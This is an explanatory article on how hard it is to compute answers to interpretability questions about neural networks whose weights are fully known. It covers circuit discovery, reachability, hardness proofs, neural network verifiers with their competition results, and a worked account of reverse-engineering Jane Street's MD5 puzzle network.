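# The computational cost of answering questions about a neural network's internals when every weight is known

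## What full access to a network gives, and what must still be computed

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does some task well. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand, and the rules it follows, if any, are not obvious from the weights. Interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work them out by studying the network's internals. Researchers who have the weights have full access to the network, meaning that they can run it at will, read every value that arises inside it and change any of those values. People who study brains or economies lack this advantage.

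A network's weights determine which parts of it produce a given behaviour, whether any input triggers a given output, and how often a rare output occurs. But someone still has to compute these answers from the weights, and for some questions the computation is too large for any computer to finish. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, has tools for identifying which questions can feasibly be answered.

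### A network small enough to question completely

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest kind of network and a building block of the transformers behind current language models. Its units, or neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every value in the layer below by a weight, sums the products, adds its own constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function. This is usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. A forward pass is one run of the whole network on one input, and is a convenient unit for measuring computation.

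Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons in between:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Four forward passes are enough to compute the network's output for every possible input.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₂ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
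| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network computes "exclusive or", which means it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. The last column shows an ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, here by setting the activation of h₂ to zero. Without h₂, the network computes plain "or".

Patching replaces a unit's activation on one input with the activation the same unit had on another. If we run the network on (1, 0) but set h₂ to 1, its value on (1, 1), the output flips from 1 to 0. Ablating h₂ on (1, 0) changes nothing, because h₂ is already zero there. A researcher who only ablated h₂, and only on that input, would miss that h₂ can change the output.

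A circuit is a subset of the units together with the connections among them, and it is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when run alone. The circuit containing h₁ and the input and output neurons, which are always kept, is sufficient on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but not on (1, 1). So whether h₂ is superfluous depends on which inputs the question covers. A local query concerns a given input or a finite set of them, while a global query concerns every input the network could receive. In this example the difference is one extra forward pass, but with a hundred binary inputs a global query covers 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

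Sixteen forward passes are enough to answer every question of this kind about the example, because the middle neurons have four subsets and each is tested on four inputs. Even in networks this small, the answer may not be unique. The forum post *How far can observation take us* describes a network trained on the same "exclusive or" task, with two middle layers of two neurons each, which was small enough for the experimenters to list every subcircuit. Several sets of neurons reproduced the right output on all four inputs, and many of these sets were not contained in one another, so asking for "the" circuit was not precise enough. To measure the cost of a query, we need to define its input and the form of its answer, such as "a sufficient circuit with at most five units, or a report that none exists".

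### The expectation that transparency makes networks easy to study

Lindsay (2023) writes in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* that artificial networks are "completely observable and controllable", and that causation is much easier to prove in them than in real neural systems because experimenters can so easily disturb and damage them. Lindsay (2022) argues at greater length in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that an experimenter can record every unit at once under any condition, alter connections or activations, and intervene during training. Biologists cannot do this even for the simplest animals they study, including the worm *C. elegans*.

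Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, collected statements like these from several fields and called them folklore. In one, the interpretability researchers Voss and colleagues remark that neuroscientists would give a great deal for the weights that researchers studying artificial networks already have. Räuker and colleagues hope that people might extract knowledge about a subject by thoroughly interpreting a system that performs well at it, and Piantadosi claims that large language models certainly contain a theory of language. The collection also includes doubters, such as Kodner, Payne and Heinz, who reply to Piantadosi that connecting parameter values to behaviour is not straightforward even when all the values are known, and is harder in larger models.

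Lindsay's 2022 paper recommends artificial networks to neuroscientists partly because researchers with a fully recorded network can't blame gaps in their explanations on unrecorded regions, as they can with a brain. She expects that they will still sometimes struggle to find a satisfying explanation, and will have to conclude that recording technology was never the only obstacle.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, from the family of chips used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. A separate team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their wiring, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. The simulation showed the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. Engineers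 also know exactly how such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers through an arithmetic unit, so Jonas and Kording could check what their methods recovered against the truth.

They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors implement small general functions such as addition, and a game fails if it needs the function that was disrupted, so it would be wrong to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

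The recordings were misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched at rates that tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five that the paper displays directly helped set that brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions identified some links correctly but missed others, including the obvious influence of the accumulator (the register that holds running results) on the other registers. Recording all 3,510 transistors together and compressing the data did pick out the chip's clock and its read-write signal, but none of these analyses revealed the sequence of fetching, decoding and calculating that engineering students learn.

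Jonas and Kording acknowledge limits to their study. Their simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so they analysed only the start-up phase, and no game isolates a single computation the way a good experiment would. The study also tested only particular methods, and their failure on a chip does not prove that every possible method would fail. The question "how does it compute?" may also have been too vague. An argument about all possible methods needs precise questions and mathematics.

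### Four abilities that come apart

Adolfi and colleagues formally defined some basic questions about circuits in neural networks and proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient procedure answers them in general. They concluded that observability and perturbability "do not appear to translate directly into efficient queriability or controllability".

The four abilities in that sentence are easy to confuse. Observing means reading weights and activations. Perturbing means setting them to chosen values and seeing what happens. Querying means getting the answer to a precise question about the network, such as what the smallest sufficient circuit for some output is. Controlling means finding a change that produces a desired behaviour. When Lindsay calls networks completely controllable, she means that an experimenter can set any internal feature to any value, which is perturbing in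 the sense used here. Finding which features to set to produce a particular behaviour is a search problem, and being able to make any single change does not solve it.

An older version of the claim concerned brains. In *Resource Demands of an Implementationist Approach to Cognition* (2023), Adolfi and van Rooij proved that deciphering neural circuits would still pose a computational difficulty even if neuroscientists had complete wiring diagrams and good tools for observing and perturbing the circuits. The lack of these is commonly blamed for neuroscience's inability to decipher circuits so far. The proofs treated biological networks as abstract graphs, so extending the results to artificial networks required new work.

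Counting is enough to show the gap. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, each experiment ablates some set of them and runs one forward pass, and we can run 1,000 passes a second.

| Units ablated together | Number of different sets | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 2 | 499,500 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 46 hours |
| 4 | about 41 billion | 16 months |
| 5 | about 8 trillion | 260 years |
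| any number | 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10³⁰¹ | never |

Networks are easy to experiment on in the sense that each experiment takes a thousandth of a second. But the number of experiments can be so large that faster hardware hardly helps. A machine that had run a billion forward passes every second since the Big Bang would by now have tested every subset of the units in a network with just 88 units.

A large number of candidates does not prove that a question is hard. A list of a thousand names has an enormous number of possible orders, but any computer can sort it in a moment without checking most of them. A complexity proof must establish whether a question about networks allows a similar shortcut.

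### Questions that are cheap

Some useful questions can be answered without a search. Reading a neuron's activation on an input takes one forward pass. Testing a named set of units takes one more pass, run with those units ablated, and a comparison of the two outputs. These measurements cover much of what Lindsay recommends artificial networks for, which is checking a hypothesis that somebody already has.

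A less obvious case is the search for neurons that stand for a concept. Neuroscientists have long discussed "grandmother neurons", more formally called gnostic neurons, which supposedly respond only to one's grandmother. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) define a query that takes a network, two sets of inputs X and Y, a threshold t and a number k. The answer is a set of at least k neurons, each with an activation of t or more on every input in X and below t on every input in Y, or a report that no such set exists.

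The obvious method is to run the network once on each input, record all the activations, and check the neurons one by one. For 1,000 neurons, 500 pictures with dogs and 500 without, this takes 1,000 forward passes and at most a million comparisons. The query takes little compute because each neuron passes or fails by itself, so there is no need to consider combinations. In the small network above, let X contain only (1, 1) and Y the other three inputs. The query then returns h₂ with a threshold of 1 and h₁ with a threshold of 2.

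That dependence on the threshold suggests the answer may be of little use. The query is local, so a neuron that separates the dog pictures from the others may respond to something else on the next picture. A neuron can also respond to a concept without affecting what the network does about it, as the brightness-tracking transistors did in the microprocessor. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which the sharpness of single neurons' responses mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and in some cases sharper responses went with worse performance. The query can also require that intervening on the neuron changes the behaviour, and Adolfi and colleagues note that it still takes little computation.

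### How complexity theory grades the rest

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it needs at most about nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the input and c is a fixed number. Such an algorithm can answer the gnostic neuron query. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough boundary of what is feasible. The boundary is generous, since n¹⁰ steps are too many in practice, but 2ⁿ steps, a number that doubles each time n grows by one, is far outside it.

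NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers anyone can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. One example is whether a network contains a sufficient circuit of at most 50 units for a particular input. The evidence is the circuit, which one forward pass can check. The definition does not cover how to find the circuit.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The classic example is CLIQUE, the problem of deciding, from a record of who knows whom, whether some k people all know one another. A polynomial-time method for CLIQUE would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This belief, written P ≠ NP, is unproven, and hardness results about networks depend on it. A problem that is NP-hard and also belongs to NP is NP-complete.

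To show that a new problem is hard, researchers use a reduction, which quickly translates a known hard problem into the new one. For example, swapping "knows" and "does not know" throughout a record of who knows whom turns each clique into a group of mutual strangers. A fast method for finding k mutual strangers would therefore find cliques of size k quickly too. Since CLIQUE is hard, finding strangers must be hard as well. Adolfi and colleagues use reductions that translate graphs into specially built MLPs.

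The class coNP is like NP, except that the "no" answers are the ones with checkable evidence. One query in the 2025 paper by Adolfi and colleagues is whether a network's output on a given input stays the same no matter which group of up to k units from a named set is ablated. A single group whose ablation changes the output proves that the answer is "no", but a "yes" answer does not in general have a comparably short proof.

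Global queries tend to fall in higher complexity classes. One example is whether there is a circuit of at most 50 units that matches the network on every possible input. A candidate circuit no longer settles the question, because checking it against every input is itself a coNP problem. Problems of the form "there is a choice such that for every case something holds" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with polynomial time at the bottom and NP and coNP at the first level. Methods that work tolerably well for NP problems do not transfer directly to the second level.

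A counting problem involves finding how many solutions exist, not just whether there is one. These problems form the class #P (read "sharp P"). One example is counting the sufficient circuits of at most 50 units for a given input. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. The count is useful in practice because a trial-and-error search is more likely to succeed when there are many solutions.

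These classes measure running time against the size of the whole input, which can be too coarse a measure. Sometimes the running time grows explosively only with one quantity that stays small in practice. If k is that quantity and n is the input size, a problem is fixed-parameter tractable when some algorithm solves it in f(k)·nᶜ steps, where c is a constant and f may grow arbitrarily fast. Checking whether an output survives the ablation of any group of up to m units from a named set is fixed-parameter tractable when k is the size of the named set. A set of 20 units has 1,048,576 subsets, so about a million forward passes suffice whether the network has a thousand neurons or a billion, though each pass through the larger network takes longer.

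W[1]-hardness is evidence that the exponential growth in running time cannot be confined to a given quantity, much as NP-hardness is evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. It rests on a similar unproven conjecture. CLIQUE is W[1]-hard when k is the size of the group. With 1,000 people and groups of ten, an algorithm that took 2ᵏ·n steps would need about a million, whereas there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten to try. Many circuit queries are hard in the same way when k is an obvious candidate, such as the depth of the network or the size of the circuit.

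All of these grades describe the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is usually believed, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every instance, but a particular trained network may be an easy instance. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this possibility. They defend worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about the structure of trained networks to assume it makes the problems easier, and they read the experiments so far as evidence that it does not. Lindsay, however, describes a study of a language model in which researchers located the neurons behind particular facts, such as the capital of Ireland, and could control the expression of a fact by changing as few as four of them. This does not contradict the hardness results, because the researchers did not have to show that four was the minimum, or that the same neurons would work as well on every possible prompt.

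## Finding an input that produces a given output

Many questions about a network's safety have the form "is there an input on which the network does X?" For example, the engineers of an aircraft collision-avoidance system may want to know whether the network ever advises a turn towards the other aircraft. Each query consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. The answer is either an input that meets the first condition and produces an output that meets the second, or a report that no such input exists. The conditions are usually linear inequalities, such as "every input lies between 0 and 1" or "the first output is larger than the second". Computer scientists call this the reachability problem.

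### Why running the network backwards does not work

Most networks have far too many possible inputs to test them all. If each layer only multiplied and added, we could work back from the desired output by solving linear equations. But when a ReLU outputs zero, we know only that the sum it received was zero or less.

Working backwards from an output gives a large set of candidate activations, many of which no input can produce. In the "exclusive or" network from the previous section, the output is 1 when h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 is zero or more. The activations h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 satisfy this, and so do h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0. But no input produces the second pair, because h₁ = 5 requires x₁ + x₂ = 5, which makes h₂ equal to 4. To find out which candidates are possible, we have to solve the original problem again for the layers below.

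Another approach is to start from an arbitrary input and improve it. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the slope of the output with respect to each input value. A program can then change each value slightly in the direction that raises the output, and repeat. Such searches often find small changes to a picture that make a network mislabel it. But the slope gives no direction where the output is flat, and a search can stop at a peak below the desired output, so a suitable input may exist even when the search fails.

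### Writing a logical formula as a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that the reachability problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their reduction starts from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem about formulas with true-or-false variables. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to find values that make every clause true. Here is a formula with three clauses:

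(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

To turn it into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three parts of a clause, a single ReLU computes whether the clause is true:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If all three parts are 0, the ReLU gives 1 and the clause is 0. If at least one part is 1, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number and gives 0, so the clause is 1. The network's output is the sum of its clauses. With B true and the other variables false, the output is 2, because the third clause is 0. Making D true as well raises the output to 3. Any input of zeros and ones that gives an output of 3 is therefore a solution to the formula. A fast method for finding such inputs in any network would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

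A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, which would ruin the translation. If every variable is one half, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause comes out as 1 even if the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues added a small group of neurons for each input to exclude such values. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that these neurons in fact let through every value between 0 and 1. They replaced them with

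ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Requiring it to be zero for every input repairs the proof. Katz and colleagues fixed the same flaw differently in a later version of their paper.

A proof of NP-completeness must also show that the problem belongs to NP. An input that produces the given output is evidence for a "yes" answer, but inputs are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues had not ruled out that writing one down might take too many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active, passing their sum on unchanged, and which are inactive, giving zero. Once these states are fixed, the whole network is linear, so linear programming can find a suitable input, or show that the list allows none, in polynomial time.

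A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ such lists, so the computation time depends mainly on the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. The problem remains NP-hard under some other restrictions. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, extends the hardness result to networks in which every neuron uses a ReLU.

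### The MD5 network

A worst-case result does not show whether anyone will encounter a network on which every search fails. Jane Street, a trading firm, built one as a public puzzle. It published all the weights, a sample input ("vegetable dog") that produces the output 0, and a suggestion to start with the last two layers. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a write-up of one solution, the network has 2,721 linear layers and takes 55 bytes of text as input. Its designers assembled it by hand from logic gates rather than training it, partly so that backpropagation would not lead to the answer.

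Jane Street describes how a university student called Alex solved it. He noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, which training would hardly have produced, and worked out what the last two layers compute. They take 16 numbers from the layer below and compare each one, v, with a fixed number x:

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

For whole numbers, this equals 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise. The final neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its output is positive only when all 16 numbers match. Alex could read the 16 target numbers from the biases, but he still needed to find an input that would produce them.

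He first wrote the network as an integer linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU needs one such variable to record whether its sum is negative. He gave the program to a solver, which ran without finishing, so he looked for ways to shrink the problem. In about 1,500 of the layers, roughly 80% of the neurons only copied a value forward, and he merged them with the neurons they copied. He dropped the ReLU wherever all the incoming weights were positive, because the sum could never be negative, and he combined neurons that had identical inputs. These and similar steps cut the number of nodes from about 2 million to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish.

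Next he calculated the largest value each node could reach, working forward one layer at a time. Many nodes had very narrow ranges, such as 0 to 1, which made it practical to translate the network into a logical formula with one true-or-false variable for each value a node could take. Katz and colleagues did the reverse in their proof. His formula had 200,000 variables. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, reduced them to 20,000 in a day and then made no further progress.

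Alex then thought about how someone would design such a puzzle. The network seemed to compute a function that is easy to run forwards but very hard to reverse. The best-known functions of this kind are hash functions, which turn a text into a short, scrambled fingerprint. The layer widths repeated a pattern exactly 32 times, and many common hash functions also work in 32 repeated blocks. Alex ran texts through the network and compared the second-to-last layer with several hashes of the same texts. MD5 matched. Its fingerprints are 128 bits long, or 16 bytes, one for each target number.

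He now knew what the network computed and which hash the input had to produce, but he still did not have the input. He had also found that the network computed the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. Hoping to exploit this, he spent two days matching the neurons to the variables of the MD5 algorithm, and traced the error to a circuit in the first seven layers that stored the length of the text incorrectly. He could then write a modified MD5 program that made the same error, but it looked just as hard to reverse. When he reported the error, he learned that it was an accident.

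Guessing was the only option left. The puzzle contained small hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most popular words without success. With a larger list he found the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

Arithmetic shows how much the hints were worth. Suppose that a computer running ordinary MD5 code can test ten million candidates a second.

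| Candidates | Number | Time to test them |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from a 10,000-word list | 10⁸ | 10 seconds |
| Pairs from a 100,000-word list | 10¹⁰ | 17 minutes |
| Random strings, until one is likely to match | 2¹²⁸, about 3 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁴ years |
| All strings of 55 bytes | 256⁵⁵, about 10¹³² | about 10¹¹⁸ years |

The third row is there because many strings share each hash. If MD5 spreads its inputs evenly, about 10⁹⁴ of the 55-byte strings have any given hash. There are probably an enormous number of passing inputs that nobody can find, although *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* calls "bitter lesson" the only input that passes.

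The same write-up reports recovering the answer in about a second and concludes that the 2,719 layers before the last two were never needed. Those layers are unnecessary only to someone who already knows that they compute MD5 and has reason to try phrases from Sutton's essay first. Understanding the algorithm did help Alex, because he could test guesses with ordinary MD5 code and stop looking for a way to run the network backwards. But if Jane Street had chosen a random string of 55 characters, he could have understood every neuron and still not found it. This example doesn't show whether training ever produces networks this hard to search.

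### How verifiers search

Programs called verifiers try to answer reachability queries with certainty. The user usually states a property that should hold for every input in some region, and the verifier searches for a proof or a counterexample (an input that violates the property). Researchers also use verifiers to certify circuits.

Take the "exclusive or" network again, but let x₁ and x₂ be any numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that the score h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 never exceeds 1. A verifier can start by propagating bounds, as Alex did:

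- The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2.
- So h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
- The score is therefore at most 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5.

The bound is too loose to prove the property because it combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, and no input produces both.

The verifier can then branch on whether h₂ is active. If h₂ is inactive, the sum is at most 1 and the score equals the sum minus 0.5, which is at most 0.5. If h₂ is active, the sum is at least 1 and the score equals 1.5 minus the sum, which is also at most 0.5. The property holds in both cases, which completes the proof. The verifier does not need to branch on h₁, because its sum is never negative and so its ReLU never changes it.

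Better bounds can make branching unnecessary. For any input, h₂ is at least half of (x₁ + x₂ − 1). Substituting this into the score cancels the sums and leaves an upper bound of 0.5. Modern verifiers carry linear bounds like this one through the network instead of plain ranges, and adjust their slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible.

In larger networks, even the best linear bounds are usually too loose to settle every question on their own, so verifiers combine them with case splitting. They compute bounds, discard every case in which the bounds prove the property, and split each remaining case on a ReLU that could still be active or inactive. With n such undecided ReLUs, there may be up to 2ⁿ cases. Each split also tightens the bounds in later layers, which may decide many other ReLUs at once, so verifiers often finish long before checking that many.

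*Reluplex* was an early demonstration that this could work on networks larger than toy examples. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method for linear programming so that it could temporarily violate the ReLU constraints, repair the violations as it went, and split into cases only on ReLUs that repeatedly needed repair. Earlier specialised tools had handled a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues analysed 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Trying every combination of active and inactive ReLUs in one of these networks would mean checking about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, but the tool still proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

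### What verifiers can solve

Verification researchers hold an annual competition, with the next round announced for July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools performed on 25 sets of problems. The 2025 rules allowed at most six hours for each set, which often left less than two minutes per problem. A tool gained 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The table shows selected results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branching.

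| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions hold in every state | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Correct advice over a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | up to 35,000 | up to 100 | No input satisfies the formula | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes keep the label | 125 of 200 |
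| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes keep the label | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Tiny pixel changes keep the label | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels keep the label | 18 of 18 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark. Verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

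The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since α,β-CROWN solved every problem on the largest network in the table but failed on over a third of the problems on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The size of the region also matters. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel change, which probably leaves most ReLUs decided from the start. The designers of the two smaller image benchmarks and the transformer benchmark removed problems that a basic method could solve, which lowers the scores. But they had also trained the CIFAR-100 networks with a verification method, which tends to make proofs easier. They had simplified the vision transformers too, which have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

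The image properties all concern small changes to a given picture, so proving them does not rule out that an entirely different picture triggers the output. The control-system benchmark covers every permitted state, but its networks have at most six inputs. One benchmark concerns language, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of its problems. However, these problems only test a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, whose input is 30 numbers summarising a sentence. They leave out the much larger language model that produces those numbers.

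The 3-SAT benchmark uses networks much like those in the hardness proof, and three tools solved every instance. This is consistent with NP-completeness, because random formulas with at most 100 variables need not be hard. Finding an input can also be much easier than proving that none exists. Another tool, PyRAT, found an input for all 50 formulas that had a solution, but proved only nine of the other 50 unsolvable.

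A verifier's answer is also only as reliable as its code and arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which every property is false but ordinary searches have trouble finding the counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team designed it, and their tool found counterexamples for all 50 problems. The results list some of these false properties as verified by two other tools, 12 by NeuralSAT and 18 by CORA.

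Because of rounding, a counterexample found on one machine may narrowly fail on another. On the CIFAR-100 problems, the tool NNV appeared to outperform α,β-CROWN by proving 190 of 200 properties. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that were within a millionth of violating the property, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong. Regardless of rounding, one of NNV's methods offers only probabilistic guarantees.

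### Transformers that read texts of any length

The networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs. A transformer can process texts of different lengths, and without a maximum length there are infinitely many texts to consider. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that this makes reachability much harder.

Their result is about a simplified kind of transformer. Transformers use attention to pass information between positions in a text. Current language models use softmax attention, which gives each position a weighted average of information from many others. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied unique hard attention, in which each position copies information only from the highest-scoring position, and ties go to the leftmost or the rightmost candidate. Their transformer accepts a text if a number computed at the last position is positive.

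They proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether such a transformer accepts any text, and also whether two of them accept the same texts. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve EXPSPACE-complete problems, whereas the hardness of NP-complete problems depends on an unproven conjecture.

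The proof uses transformers that accept a text only if it is a correct record of another machine's computation. The record numbers the cells of the machine's memory in binary so that attention can compare the relevant cells. N binary digits are enough to number 2ᴺ cells, so the transformer can stay small. A machine with that much memory can run for roughly 2 to the power 2ᴺ steps, and the record must include every step. For N = 10, the number of steps has 309 digits. The shortest text that a small transformer accepts may therefore be too long for anyone to find or write down.

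The hardness result holds even if every value in the transformer is an integer with a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer and colleagues also cite a proof that the problem is undecidable for softmax attention when precision is finite but has no upper limit, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

The EXPSPACE result depends on unlimited text length, however, and real language models have a maximum. If the limit is short enough for a forward pass to be practical, anyone can check a proposed text by running the model on it, and the question of whether a triggering text exists is again in NP. The search is still very large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens.

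## Finding the smallest set of neurons that produces a behaviour

Researchers who want to explain a behaviour usually already have an input that produces it, but they do not know which neurons are responsible. One way to make the question precise is to look for a small circuit that gives the same output as the whole network when run alone. The search is motivated by the circuit hypothesis, the idea that a network may implement each of its abilities in a small part of itself. Adolfi and colleagues define the query like this:

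- Given: an MLP M, an input x and a size limit u.
- Return: a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x), or a report that no such circuit exists.

M(x) is the whole network's output on x, and C(x) is the circuit's. The input and output neurons, which every circuit includes, count towards the limit. The query needs a limit because otherwise the whole network would always be a correct answer.

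Running a circuit alone has the same effect as setting every other neuron to zero. Critics object that zero is arbitrary. If a neuron never outputs zero in normal use, setting it to zero sends unusual signals to later layers, and the circuit may behave differently than it does inside the network. Adolfi and colleagues accept the criticism but argue that removing neurons is justified in at least some cases. They analyse patching, a common alternative, as a separate query.

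This is the local query. In the global version, C(x) must equal M(x) for every possible input.

### Minimal and minimum circuits

"Smallest" can mean two things. A minimum circuit has the fewest neurons of all the sufficient circuits in the network. A minimal circuit stops being sufficient if we remove any one or more of its neurons.

Suppose a network has one input neuron, three middle neurons a, b and c, and one output neuron. On the input 1, a outputs 2, while b and c output 1 each. The output neuron adds these values and gives 1 if the total is 2 or more. The circuit with a as its only middle neuron is sufficient and has three neurons. The circuit with b and c is also sufficient and has four. It is minimal, because removing either b or c lowers the total to 1 and changes the output, but it is not minimum. Someone who reached it by removing neurons from the network would find that every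 remaining neuron was needed, and would not know that a smaller circuit existed.

Removing more neurons can also restore an output that an earlier removal changed. The "exclusive or" network from the first section outputs 0 on (1, 1). Ablating h₂ changes the output to 1, but ablating h₁ as well changes it back to 0. So h₂ looks essential while h₁ is present, even though the input and output neurons alone are sufficient on this input. Testing neurons one at a time can therefore miss a smaller circuit, so the definition of a minimal circuit covers the removal of any group of neurons.

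### Turning cliques into circuits

To prove that the circuit query is NP-hard, Adolfi and colleagues translate CLIQUE, the problem of finding k people who all know one another, into it. The translation produces a network with four layers:

- one input neuron;
- one neuron for each person, which copies the input;
- one neuron for each pair of people who know each other, which computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the activations of those two people's neurons;
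- one output neuron, which adds up the pair neurons and gives 1 if the total is at least k(k − 1)/2, and 0 otherwise.

A group of k people contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If the record contains V people and E acquainted pairs, the network has V + E + 2 neurons. The input x is 1. A pair neuron is active only if the circuit contains the neurons of both people, because if either is missing, the pair neuron computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

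Suppose we are looking for three people who all know one another among Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, and every pair except Cara and Dan is acquainted. With four people and five acquainted pairs, the network has 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 neurons. It outputs 1 if at least three pair neurons are active. For a group of k people, the proof sets the size limit to k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2, which here is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

| Person neurons kept | Pair neurons kept | Circuit size | Active pair neurons | Output |
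|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | All five | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Ann, Ben, Cara | Ann–Ben, Ann–Cara, Ben–Cara | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Ann, Cara, Dan | Ann–Ben, Ann–Cara, Ann–Dan | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | Ann–Ben, Ann–Cara | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | Ann–Ben, Ann–Cara, Ann–Dan | 9 | 3 | 1 |

A circuit of eight neurons contains six of the nine middle neurons, which can be chosen in 84 ways. Only two of these choices give the right output. One consists of the neurons for Ann, Ben and Cara and for the three pairs they form. The other consists of the corresponding neurons for Ann, Ben and Dan. These two trios are also the only groups of three who all know one another.

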